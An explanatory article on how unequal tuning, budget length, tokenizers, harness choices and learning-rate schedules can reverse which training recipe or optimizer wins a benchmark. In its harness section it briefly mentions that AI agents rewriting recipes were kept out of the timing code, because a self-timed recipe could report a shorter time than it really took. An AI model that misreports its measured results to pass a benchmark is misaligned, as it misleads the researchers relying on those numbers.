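# How Hidden Hyperparameter and Harness Choices Change Which Training Recipe Wins a Benchmark

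## What does a benchmark comparison of two training recipes measure?

A training recipe is the full set of choices used to train a machine-learning model: the architecture, the data, the optimizer, the schedule and the code that runs them. Researchers who propose a new recipe usually compare it with an existing one, the baseline, by running both on a benchmark, which is a shared task with set rules, and reporting a number for each. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of well over a hundred training algorithms, most of them less than seven years old at the time. Each came with a claim of significant benefits, but most practitioners have never used any of them.

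The claims are hard to settle partly because the result of a comparison depends on several things besides the recipe.

### The parts of a training run

A language model with 124 million adjustable weights, for example, is small enough to train in minutes on one large server. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, the code feeds the model batches of text and computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error.

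The optimizer is the rule that turns those gradients into changes of the weights. AdamW, the usual default, scales each weight's change using a running average of how large that weight's gradients have been. Muon, a newer rule, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of project notes by Muon's developers, Muon replaces the update matrix, whose singular value decomposition is $USV^\top$, with approximately $UV^\top$. Every direction in the matrix then gets a step of about the same size.

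Both rules have numbers that the user must choose. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the weight decay sets how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero. A schedule typically raises the learning rate over the first steps and lowers it toward the end, and the user must also choose its length. Settings like these, which are chosen by people rather than learned from the data, are called hyperparameters. People usually find good values by training the model at several settings and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss (the average prediction error on held-out text).

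That search has its own budget, separate from the budget for a single run. The training budget is what one run may use, in steps, tokens, arithmetic operations or time. The tuning budget is the number of settings the search tries, or the computing time it uses. Someone who tries twenty learning rates for ten minutes each has a training budget of ten minutes and a tuning budget of twenty settings, or 200 minutes.

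Each run also starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so the same recipe with a new seed ends at a slightly different loss. The harness is the code and machines that launch runs, enforce limits, compute scores and decide which runs count. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let AI agents rewrite recipes but did not let them change the harness. On an image-classification task, a shell script outside the recipe timed the runs, because a recipe that timed itself could print a shorter time than it actually took.

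### The score and its inputs

With these pieces the measured score can be written as a function of six inputs:

$$\text{score} = f(r, h, b, m, e, s)$$

Here $r$ is the recipe with its hyperparameters unset, $h$ the hyperparameter values, $b$ the training budget, $m$ the hardware, $e$ the harness and $s$ the seed. Separating $r$ from $h$ follows Dahl and colleagues, who describe most training algorithms as templates that can't be run until their hyperparameters are set.

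A difference in score can be attributed to the recipe only if the other five inputs are equal or equally well chosen. The budget, hardware and harness should be equal, and a researcher can usually make them so. If the baseline's published score comes from a different machine, the researcher can do a calibration run, which is a fresh run of the unmodified baseline on the same hardware and harness as the new recipe. Using the same seed doesn't equalize luck between two recipes that use their random numbers differently, so it makes sense to run several seeds of each and compare averages.

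Hyperparameters are the hard case, because making them equal can be plainly unfair. AdamW and Muon produce updates of different sizes, and a learning rate that suits one may be hopeless for the other. Each recipe needs its own good setting. Let $F(r, h)$ be the average loss over seeds with budget, hardware and harness held constant, and let $h^*_A$ and $h^*_B$ be the best settings that exist for a baseline $A$ and a new recipe $B$. The lead that a paper reports for $B$ then splits into three parts:

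$$F(A,h_A)-F(B,h_B) = \big[F(A,h^*_A)-F(B,h^*_B)\big] + \big[F(A,h_A)-F(A,h^*_A)\big] - \big[F(B,h_B)-F(B,h^*_B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the recipes at their best. The second is what the baseline loses through imperfect tuning, and the third is what the new recipe loses the same way. Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that $A$ could reach a loss of 3.30 and $B$ could reach 3.31. The researcher copies $A$'s settings from an old paper and gets 3.34, then tunes $B$ carefully and gets 3.31. The paper reports that $B$ wins by 0.03, even though $A$ is the better recipe.

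Nobody observes $h^*$. A search finds only the best of the settings it tried, so a researcher cannot check that the two shortfalls are equal and has to equalize the search effort instead. Matching the number of trials is not enough, because the result also depends on the range of values searched. The best setting in a wide range is at least as good as the best in a narrower range inside it, but twenty random trials may miss it. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning protocol, including the search range, has to count as part of the method, so one optimizer with two protocols is in effect two methods. This makes the comparison well defined, but the winner is then "AdamW, searched over this range with twenty trials", and most people want a more general answer.

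A trial count also leaves out some tuning. A researcher who tries a thousand ideas on a few tasks and publishes the one that works "without much tuning" has done the tuning by choosing among ideas. The bias can favour the baseline too. Dahl and colleagues remark that it is unsurprising when Adam, AdamW's predecessor, does well on architectures that people built while training with Adam.

### Fixed budget or fixed target

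Each recipe's validation loss can be plotted as a curve against time. In a fixed-budget comparison, the benchmark designer chooses a time, such as ten minutes, and the recipe whose curve is lower at that point wins. In a fixed-target comparison, the designer chooses a loss, such as 3.28, and the recipe whose curve reaches it first wins. The time a recipe takes to reach that loss is its time-to-target.

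Training curves are noisy and often cross, sometimes several times, and then the winner depends on the point at which they are compared. If one curve stayed below the other throughout, the choice of format would not affect which recipe wins. Averaging over the whole curve does not solve the problem, because it rewards early gains that have disappeared by the end of training, when the model is ready to use.

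The loss curves also depend on what the researcher was tuning for. A common schedule lowers the learning rate gradually until the end of the run, so the loss comes down later when the budget is longer. A researcher who wants the lowest final loss therefore has good reason to allow many steps, while one who wants speed uses as few as the target permits. Dahl and colleagues describe an unfair comparison in which a new method, tuned to reach an old published result quickly, beats an old method that was never tuned for speed. They accept a comparison only if both methods were tuned for the same goal.

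Each format leaves some choices to the designer. With a fixed budget, the designer has to pick a unit. A step count ignores how much computation each step takes, and it is meaningless if entrants may redefine a step. A time limit accounts for the extra computation but also penalizes a good idea that is implemented slowly. The length of the budget determines whether slow starters have time to catch up. A limit on training alone also leaves scoring time unrestricted. A language model can often predict a token better if the harness shows it more of the preceding text, so the evaluation method can lower the loss with no change to the training.

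Whoever runs a fixed-target comparison must set the threshold and decide how many seeds must pass it, or whether only their average must. They must also decide whether the clock includes the time spent compiling the training code for the hardware. If the harness checks the loss only every hundred steps, it can record a crossing up to a hundred steps late. A recipe that levels off just short of the target usually gets no finite time, however fast it was up to that point. The harness can also contain errors in either format.

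### Loss per token and bits per byte

The threshold of 3.28 is a loss in nats per token, which means it uses natural logarithms of the model's probabilities. A model at this threshold gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of $e^{-3.28}$, about 3.8% or one in 27, over the validation text.

A loss per token is comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. A tokenizer with long tokens makes fewer predictions per page, and each prediction is harder. Bits per byte (bpb) corrects for this by spreading the total loss over the bytes of the text, whose number no tokenizer can alter:

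$$\text{bpb} = \frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The second factor is the average number of tokens the tokenizer produces per byte of text. The result is the number of bits per byte that an ideal compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. *The Pile* (2021), a paper about a large text collection, recommends this measure and reports 0.29335 tokens per byte for GPT-2, an OpenAI model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses this formula. A loss of 3.28 is 4.73 bits per token, or about 1.39 bits per byte at GPT-2's ratio. The bits-per-byte figure would be somewhat lower on ordinary web prose, because the collection also contains code and other material that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into shorter pieces.

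The correction matters most where entrants may choose their own tokenizer. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of the contest of the same name, reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a 1,024-token vocabulary and about 3.7 for an 8,192-token vocabulary. A model with the small vocabulary and a loss of 2.00 therefore has the same score, 1.20 bpb, as a model with the large vocabulary and a loss of 3.08.

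Bpb is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though people often describe it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider an untrained model that gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its loss is $\ln V$, so its bpb is $\log_2 V$ times the tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises $\log_2 V$ and lowers the tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text with a standard kind of tokenizer, the product is smallest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. With the two vocabularies from Parameter Golf, the untrained scores are roughly 4.17 and 3.51, and the larger vocabulary starts 0.65 bpb ahead.

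Bpb is still a valid measure of compression, but it measures the tokenizer and model together. The tokenizer's head start counts toward a recipe's merit when the tokenizer is part of that recipe. It is an error to change both the tokenizer and the optimizer and then credit the optimizer for the head start.

### Four benchmarks

AlgoPerf comes from a working group of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. Dahl and colleagues introduced it, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has nine tasks ranging from speech recognition to reconstructing MRI scans. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest on GitHub, where anyone may post a faster run. Its rules date from 2024 and early 2025, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), an account of a record attempt, shows that the same target and hardware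 were still in use in May 2026.

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* gives the limits, and Mintlify's *record submissions*, a page of contest documentation, adds the evaluation conditions. CIFAR-10 Airbench96 was developed from a recipe in Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024). CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the version of Airbench96 that Ning and colleagues used. A100 and H100 are two generations of Nvidia's data-center processors (GPUs), and FineWeb is a public collection of filtered web text.

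| Benchmark | Fixed | Open to change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPerf | Nine tasks, each with its data, model, quality target and time limit; four A100 GPUs | Update rule, optimizer state, selection of training data, batch size per task, preparation for evaluation | Wall-clock time to each target, relative to the fastest entry and combined over all tasks |
| NanoGPT speedrun | FineWeb training and validation tokens; mean validation loss of 3.28 or less; eight H100 GPUs | Nearly everything else, including architecture, optimizer, batch size and sequence length; no extra compiler settings | Training time, with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss meets the target |
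| Parameter Golf | FineWeb data; 16 MB for code and compressed weights together; ten minutes of training on eight H100 GPUs and at most ten more for evaluation | Architecture, optimizer, compression, evaluation method; also the tokenizer, if the entrant proves that the bpb is correct | Validation bpb, lower being better |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | CIFAR-10 images; mean accuracy of at least 96% over ten seeds; timing by a script outside the recipe | Architecture, optimizer, image augmentation, loss function, regularization | Wall-clock training time |

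Parameter Golf is the only fixed-budget benchmark of the four. The benchmarks also differ in how much counts as part of the recipe. AlgoPerf holds the model constant, so a faster time is evidence of a better training algorithm. A speedrun entrant may change both the architecture and the optimizer in one submission, and Kasimbeg and colleagues observe that the record time then doesn't show how much each change contributed. In Parameter Golf, a win may come from better compression of the trained weights.

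AlgoPerf is also the only one of the four benchmarks that limits how much an entrant may tune for each task. On its external-tuning track, the entrant submits one search range or list of settings for all tasks, and the organizers sample from it. On its self-tuning track, the entrant must use one configuration for all nine tasks, and any search counts toward the measured training time. The other three benchmarks don't limit tuning before submission. However, the baseline in an open contest is normally the previous record, which was set by someone trying to win, so it is somewhat less likely to be poorly tuned. Competitors with unequal access to GPUs will still have done different amounts of tuning.

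## How far can unequal tuning change which recipe wins?

Tuning only the learning rate can make a standard AdamW baseline train up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* with a model of about 100 million parameters (adjustable weights), starting from the AdamW settings in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. Several papers since 2020 had used those same settings as the baseline for a new optimizer, which they reported was about twice as fast as AdamW.

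Speedups this large correspond to small differences in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the arithmetic. If the loss $L$ falls with the amount of computation $C$ as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

Estimates of $\alpha$ for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computation, so a slightly mistuned baseline can make a new recipe look much faster than it is.

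### How tuning enters a comparison unnoticed

In the GPT-3 case, researchers took the baseline's settings from an old paper without retuning them. Giving both recipes the same settings can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, does best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW does best at about 0.1. A comparison that fixes weight decay at AdamW's value therefore handicaps Lion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns against errors in both directions. It lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including warmup length, batch size and numerical precision.

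*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) measured how much of the reported gain from "scaled" weight decay in Muon, compared with the usual constant form, came from shared settings. When both forms used the same learning rate and weight decay, the scaled form won by 0.035 bits per byte, equivalent to a 1.52× saving in computation. Tuning each form separately cut the lead to 0.0026 bits per byte, or 1.03×, so about 0.032 of the original lead arose because the shared settings suited the scaled form better. The remaining lead seems to be real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0018 to 0.0034. Tuning may explain less of the gain in models of practical size, because these were tiny models with 2 to 15 million active parameters, and the share of the lead that survived tuning rose from about 10% to 21% over that range.

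Researchers can also overlook settings they don't think of as tunable. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) re-examined recipes that train a model on synthetic data before any text. One recipe uses the output of cellular automata, grids of symbols that change step by step under a fixed rule. Under the original scheme for choosing the random starting weights, the synthetic data lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 5.4%. Stern and colleagues then drew the starting values of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, from a much narrower distribution. Both recipes improved, but the text-only baseline improved more, and the gap closed. When they tuned the starting scheme for every method, synthetic data still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by one billion.

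The search range can also favour one recipe. If the best learning rates of two recipes differ by a factor of ten, a narrow range around the new recipe's best value leaves out the baseline's. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that even studies that ran systematic grid searches chose the ranges by hand for each dataset.

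People usually choose a range based on earlier runs, and papers rarely count those runs. For most of their experiments, Stern and colleagues used the default starting weights of NanoChat, an open-source training codebase, because its community had tuned them well. That community mostly trains on ordinary text, so the text-only baseline probably benefited from an unknown number of earlier tuning runs. Some evidence suggests this did not decide the result. At the largest text budget where Stern and colleagues compared starting weights, the NanoChat default was also best for the synthetic-data recipes.

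### Ten optimizers with separate searches

Wen and colleagues tried to remove these problems by tuning ten optimizers separately, including AdamW. They tested an eleventh, Sophia, in an appendix. Their models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. For each size, they varied the amount of training data from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio, which is about 20 training tokens per parameter and gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At 8×, the largest model trained on 193 billion tokens.

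The search had three stages. In the first, Wen and colleagues started from each optimizer's published settings, varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, and kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. For AdamW, the grid covered the learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size, gradient clipping and three internal constants. They ran the search for six combinations of model size and data. In one of these searches, doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

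A full search was too expensive for larger runs, so the second stage covered only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted between the six combinations. AdamW had four of these: learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size. Muon had only the learning rate. Searching these in six more combinations gave twelve sets of near-optimal settings per optimizer. In the third stage, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to the twelve best values of each hyperparameter $h$, as a function of model size $N$ and data $D$:

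$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

They used the curve to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. To check the predictions, they ran a complete search for AdamW at that size with 1× data. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

The speedup is the number of training tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used. AdamW's number is estimated from a curve fitted to its loss as a function of training tokens. The speedup leaves out the extra time that an optimizer like Muon needs for each step, which earlier work put below 10% with a good implementation.

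No optimizer was more than about 1.4× as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, Soap and Kron, all multiply gradients by matrices. They were about 1.3× as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1× as fast at 1.2 billion, where the advantage no longer showed in downstream tests. With 8× data, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% over ten tests of language and reasoning, and the Muon model averaged 67.0%.

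Earlier papers had claimed between 1.4× and 2×, and sometimes more. Wen and colleagues went through their setups to find out why.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | What Wen and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | AdamW's learning rate was below 0.0006; incomplete shuffling of the data had made higher rates unstable |
| MARS | 2× | Similar baseline; the paper's first version itself showed AdamW doing much better at 0.003 |
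| Muon, in a replication by the developers of Kimi | 2× | AdamW's learning rate was 0.0008 to 0.0009; some comparisons stopped before the learning rate had fully decayed |
| SWAN and DION | 2–3× | Runs used less than 1× Chinchilla data |
| SPlus | 2× | Models trained at a constant learning rate |
| Soap | 1.4× | The authors tuned the baseline separately; the speedup here was 1.2–1.3× on the 300M and 520M models |

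The Soap paper was one of the few that ran a separate search for the baseline, and its claim came closest to the new measurement, as we would expect if weak baselines had inflated the other claims. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its data loader made low learning rates look best, so the baseline was still weak despite the tuning.

### Thin margins and longer runs

The leads at 1.2 billion parameters are small enough for ordinary tuning errors to reverse them. With 4× data, AdamW reached a loss of 2.787. Muon reached 2.780 at a learning rate of 0.004 and 2.793 at 0.008, so doubling the rate put it behind AdamW. The higher rate was a plausible choice, because it was the better of the two for Muon with 1× data. With 8× data, Muon's lead over AdamW was only 0.004, close to the 0.003 error that Wen and colleagues found in their prediction of AdamW's settings.

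The best optimizer also changed with the length of the run. Muon led at one to four times the Chinchilla data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Wen and colleagues suggest that these two benefit on long runs from keeping a running average of squared gradients, which Muon does not do. They then extended some runs to 16 times and reported that Soap beat Muon on the 300-million-parameter model, though the losses in their appendix are nearly tied, at 2.990 and 2.991. They also reported that AdamW with Nesterov momentum beat Muon on the 130-million-parameter model, with a loss of 3.200 against 3.202. That Muon run used a learning rate of 0.008. The appendix also lists a Muon run at half that rate, which ended at 3.192, lower than the AdamW run.

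Rankings also changed during training as the learning rate decayed. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only after each has finished its planned training run.

### Whether the speedup shrinks with model size

Better baselines cut the highest speedup from the claimed 2× to 1.4×, and larger models cut it further to the measured 1.1×. Qiu and colleagues argue that the second drop may also be a tuning problem. They worked out how the learning rate should change with a model's width and depth for each optimizer, and they made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, the speedups of Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo over a well-tuned AdamW stayed near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the speedup quickly vanished as the models grew.

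The search in Wen and colleagues leaves some room for this explanation. At 1.2 billion parameters and 1× data, their appendix lists twenty settings for AdamW and two for Muon. Muon has fewer because its learning rate was the only hyperparameter that had needed adjustment between smaller models. But they searched one hyperparameter at a time, which can miss settings that have to be changed together. *Tune the Baseline First*, for example, tunes the learning rate and weight decay jointly through their product.

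*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speedup of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which holds the norm of the weight matrices constant instead of using weight decay, was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. Across the three studies, speedup estimates for matrix-based optimizers at around a billion parameters range from 1.1× to 1.4×, all below 2×, depending on how the researchers controlled the weights and scaled the settings.

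Extrapolating further is risky. Wen and colleagues predicted from their own runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 1× data. In the later paper, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's at 8 billion parameters, but MuonH is a different variant of Muon, and the researchers chose both optimizers' settings by hand.

### The expected best of k trials

All of these comparisons are meant to measure each recipe's best possible result. A user with a small tuning budget may not reach that result, so a recipe that is easy to tune can be the better choice. Probability theory gives a way to compare recipes at every budget.

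Suppose a search draws $k$ settings at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that a single random setting scores $x$ or less. The best of $k$ settings scores $x$ or less only if all of them do, so its distribution is $G(x)^k$. In practice, a researcher can run a large number $N$ of random settings once and sort the scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$. The expected best of $k$ draws from this library, with replacement, is

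$$E[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that $v_i$ is the best score drawn.

Take two hypothetical recipes. Recipe A scores 70 with any settings. Recipe B scores 75 with 10% of settings and 60 with the rest. The chance that $k$ trials all miss B's good settings is $0.9^k$, so B's expected best score is

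$$75\,(1-0.9^k) + 60 \times 0.9^k = 75 - 15 \times 0.9^k$$

B's expected score is 61.5 after one trial, 66.1 after five and 69.8 after ten. It overtakes A at the eleventh trial, with 70.3, and reaches 73.2 by the twentieth. A would therefore win a benchmark with a tuning budget of five trials and lose one with a budget of twenty, although neither recipe has changed.

The number of trials B needs to overtake A depends on whether the benchmark measures how often each recipe wins or its expected score. B wins a single comparison whenever its search finds at least one good setting, which becomes more likely than not at the seventh trial. B needs more trials to lead on expected score because it trails by 10 points when its search fails and leads by only 5 when the search succeeds.

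The formula also shows how much unreported trials can raise the expected score. Suppose B's inventor tried thirty random settings during development, then five more, and reported the best of all thirty-five as the result of a five-trial search. The expected score would be 74.6, compared with 66.1 for someone who tried only five random settings. When good settings are rarer, even a large search is unreliable. If only 1% of settings are good, a sweep of 100, the size AlgoPerf has used, finds one about 63% of the time.

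Teja S and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea. They define an optimizer as an update rule together with the probability distribution from which the search draws its settings. As with Dahl and colleagues' rule that the search range is part of the method, an inventor who knows where good settings lie has to write that knowledge down. On each of nine tasks, including image classification and language processing, they ran the optimizers with randomly drawn settings and calculated the expected result at different tuning budgets. They compared several versions of Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights. SGD reached the top result on some tasks after careful tuning, but across all nine, the most reliable choice was Adam with only its learning rate tuned, even at large budgets.

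### Does random search overstate the cost of tuning?

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, object that nobody tunes the way random search does, running every bad setting to the end. A person stops the run when they see the loss explode. Counting full trials therefore penalizes an optimizer that works very well in a narrow range of settings and fails visibly outside it.

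In the example above, suppose a researcher can recognize B's bad settings after a tenth of a run. Eleven trials contain on average 1.1 good settings, which run to the end, and 9.9 bad ones, which are stopped after a tenth of a run. The total is about 2.1 full runs instead of eleven, so B becomes attractive at a much smaller budget.

Xiong and colleagues replace random search with Hyperband, an algorithm that starts many settings on a small budget, drops the worst and gives the others more time. To test whether this resembles human tuning, they asked people to find the best of ten learning rates for SGD on CIFAR-10, and let them pause or stop any run. The participants' average progress was closer to Hyperband's than to random search's. This is fairly weak evidence, because the test covered only one task and one hyperparameter. The rates also ran from 0.00000001 to 10, so most would have been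 easy to reject. When Xiong and colleagues used Hyperband to compare seven optimizers on tasks from image classification to reinforcement learning, no optimizer won on every task.

The objection has some replies. Teja S and colleagues ended a run early once its validation loss had stopped improving for more than two passes through the data. They also report that their conclusions held when they measured the budget in time instead of trials. Independent trials also have a practical advantage, because one library of runs gives the expected result at every budget. Hyperband's decisions depend on earlier results, so a researcher has to repeat the whole search to estimate its average result, and must also choose Hyperband's own settings.

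A more serious problem is that early stopping works only if early results predict final ones. In the AdamW search by Wen and colleagues at 1.2 billion parameters, the best learning rate, 0.002, gave a loss of 2.905. A rate of 0.008 gave 7.347, an obvious failure, but a rate of 0.004 gave 2.916, and a gap that small is hard to predict partway through a run. Wen and colleagues also found weight-decay settings that lowered the loss faster at first and then levelled off, so an early-stopping rule could drop the eventual winner. Early stopping can discard settings that fail outright with little compute, but it doesn't greatly reduce the compute needed to choose among good ones, and close comparisons between recipes depend on that choice.

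How much tuning effort should count also depends on the user. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a company that retrains the same model every day on fresh data. The company can reuse its settings, so the best achievable result matters more to it than the effort of one search.

### Fine-tuning methods

The learning rate can also reverse the ranking of methods for adapting a trained language model to a new task. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices per layer, whose product is added to those weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) collected 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned all three of the learning rate, the batch size and the rank, which sets the size of the small matrices.

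Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. One variant, PiSSA, starts the small matrices from the largest components of the original weights, whereas plain LoRA starts them so that their product is zero. The table shows the accuracy of plain LoRA and PiSSA on mathematics problems, using a one-billion-parameter model and a batch size of 64. Each figure is an average of three runs.

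| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA scores almost four points higher than LoRA when both use a learning rate of 0.00011, but more than four points lower when both use 0.0011. When each method uses its best learning rate, they differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

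Part of the reason is that a steeply curved loss surface requires smaller steps. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest curvature. On another small model, Lee and colleagues measured about ten times as much curvature at PiSSA's starting point as at LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

The best accuracies of all ten methods on that model were within 0.84 points of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found that several variants beat LoRA at small learning rates but lost their lead as LoRA approached its best result. One of them, LoRA+, trains one of LoRA's two matrices at 16 times the base learning rate, so its advantage at a low base rate is unsurprising.

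This doesn't show that every variant is useless. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the gaps between tuned methods reached 1.8 points on the largest model (13 billion parameters), and the order of the methods changed with the LoRA rank. They kept the schedule and warmup fixed. They also mention LoRA-One, a variant they did not test. The LoRA-One paper reports a gain of about two points after a broad learning-rate search.

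The problem predates LoRA. In 2018, Melis and colleagues gave equal tuning to the LSTM, then a standard architecture for language models, and two newer designs that had supposedly improved on it, and found that the plain LSTM performed best.

### Training datasets and linguistic conclusions

Companies often choose training data by training a small model on each candidate dataset with identical settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that these settings can decide the choice. They compared DCLM, a public web dataset, with a version they had deduplicated more strictly. A 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the original at a common learning rate, but better on the stricter version at a slightly higher one. The reversal appeared in validation loss and in average accuracy on five tests, over three seeds.

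A calculation for a single training step suggests how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation data, $H$ the curvature of the validation loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. The change in validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so a dataset that leads at a small $\eta$ can fall behind at a larger one.

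Wang and colleagues then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the order with that of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. At much lower rates it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. They recommend rates of 0.00001 to 0.000001, about ten to a hundred times lower than usual. A model learns very little at such rates, and its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. That was enough to predict the ranking in these experiments, where the larger models had up to one billion parameters and training made a single pass through the data. It may not be enough when training repeats the data many times.

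Linguists have a related problem when they train language models to study how people process language. *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replicated three earlier studies while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some conclusions about what the models had learned, and even reversed the ranking of models. A difference that a linguist attributes to a model's architecture may therefore come from its training settings. Ning, Zhu and colleagues suggest that future studies report how much the results vary across settings.

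## How does the length of a fixed training budget favour some recipes?

Suppose that two recipes, each with well-chosen settings, reach the following losses after $t$ units of training:

$$L_A(t) = 3.0 + t^{-0.5} \qquad\qquad L_B(t) = 2.9 + 1.4\,t^{-0.5}$$

At $t = 4$, A has the lower loss, 3.5 compared with 3.6 for B. By $t = 64$, B has the lower loss, 3.075 compared with 3.125 for A. A's loss minus B's is $0.1 - 0.4\,t^{-0.5}$, which is zero at $t = 16$. A will therefore win on a benchmark with a budget of 10 units, and B will win on one with a budget of 20, even if both designers do everything else correctly.

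The only early sign of the reversal is that B's deficit shrinks from 0.3 at $t = 1$ to 0.1 at $t = 4$. To predict the crossing from this, a researcher would need to know the shape of both curves, and real training curves are more complicated than these two.

### Why the schedule has to fit the run

Language-model developers often use cosine decay, a schedule that lowers the learning rate from its peak $\eta_{\max}$ to about zero along half a cosine wave:

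$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the planned length of the run, set before training begins, and the learning rate at every step depends on it. At step 10,000, a run planned for 10,000 steps has finished its decay, one planned for 20,000 steps is at half its peak rate, and one planned for 100,000 steps is at 98% of its peak.

These three runs would have quite different losses at step 10,000. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains why by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the valley floor but also makes them bounce between the steep sides. Lowering the rate lets them settle, and much of the visible drop in loss happens then. A run that stops while its rate is still high ends with a higher loss than the same recipe could have reached in the same number of steps.

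Experiments and theory both support matching the length of a cosine schedule to the length of the training run. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the best result at each step count came from the cosine schedule of that length. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives a theoretical bound on the loss that is also lowest when the cosine ends exactly where the run ends. In *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), Meterez, Nair and colleagues tuned separate cosine runs for budgets from 1 to 32 times the Chinchilla ratio. At intermediate points, the longest run's loss was well above that of the runs planned for those lengths.

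Continuing a finished run doesn't work well. By then the learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again causes loss spikes from which the model recovers slowly.

The curves for A and B above are therefore meaningful only if each point is the final loss of a separate run planned for that length. Comparing the losses halfway through a long run can give a different winner, even if both recipes use the same schedule. A recipe that tolerates a high learning rate can lead early, while another gains more from the learning-rate decay. This may be why Wen and colleagues saw optimizers change rank late in training.

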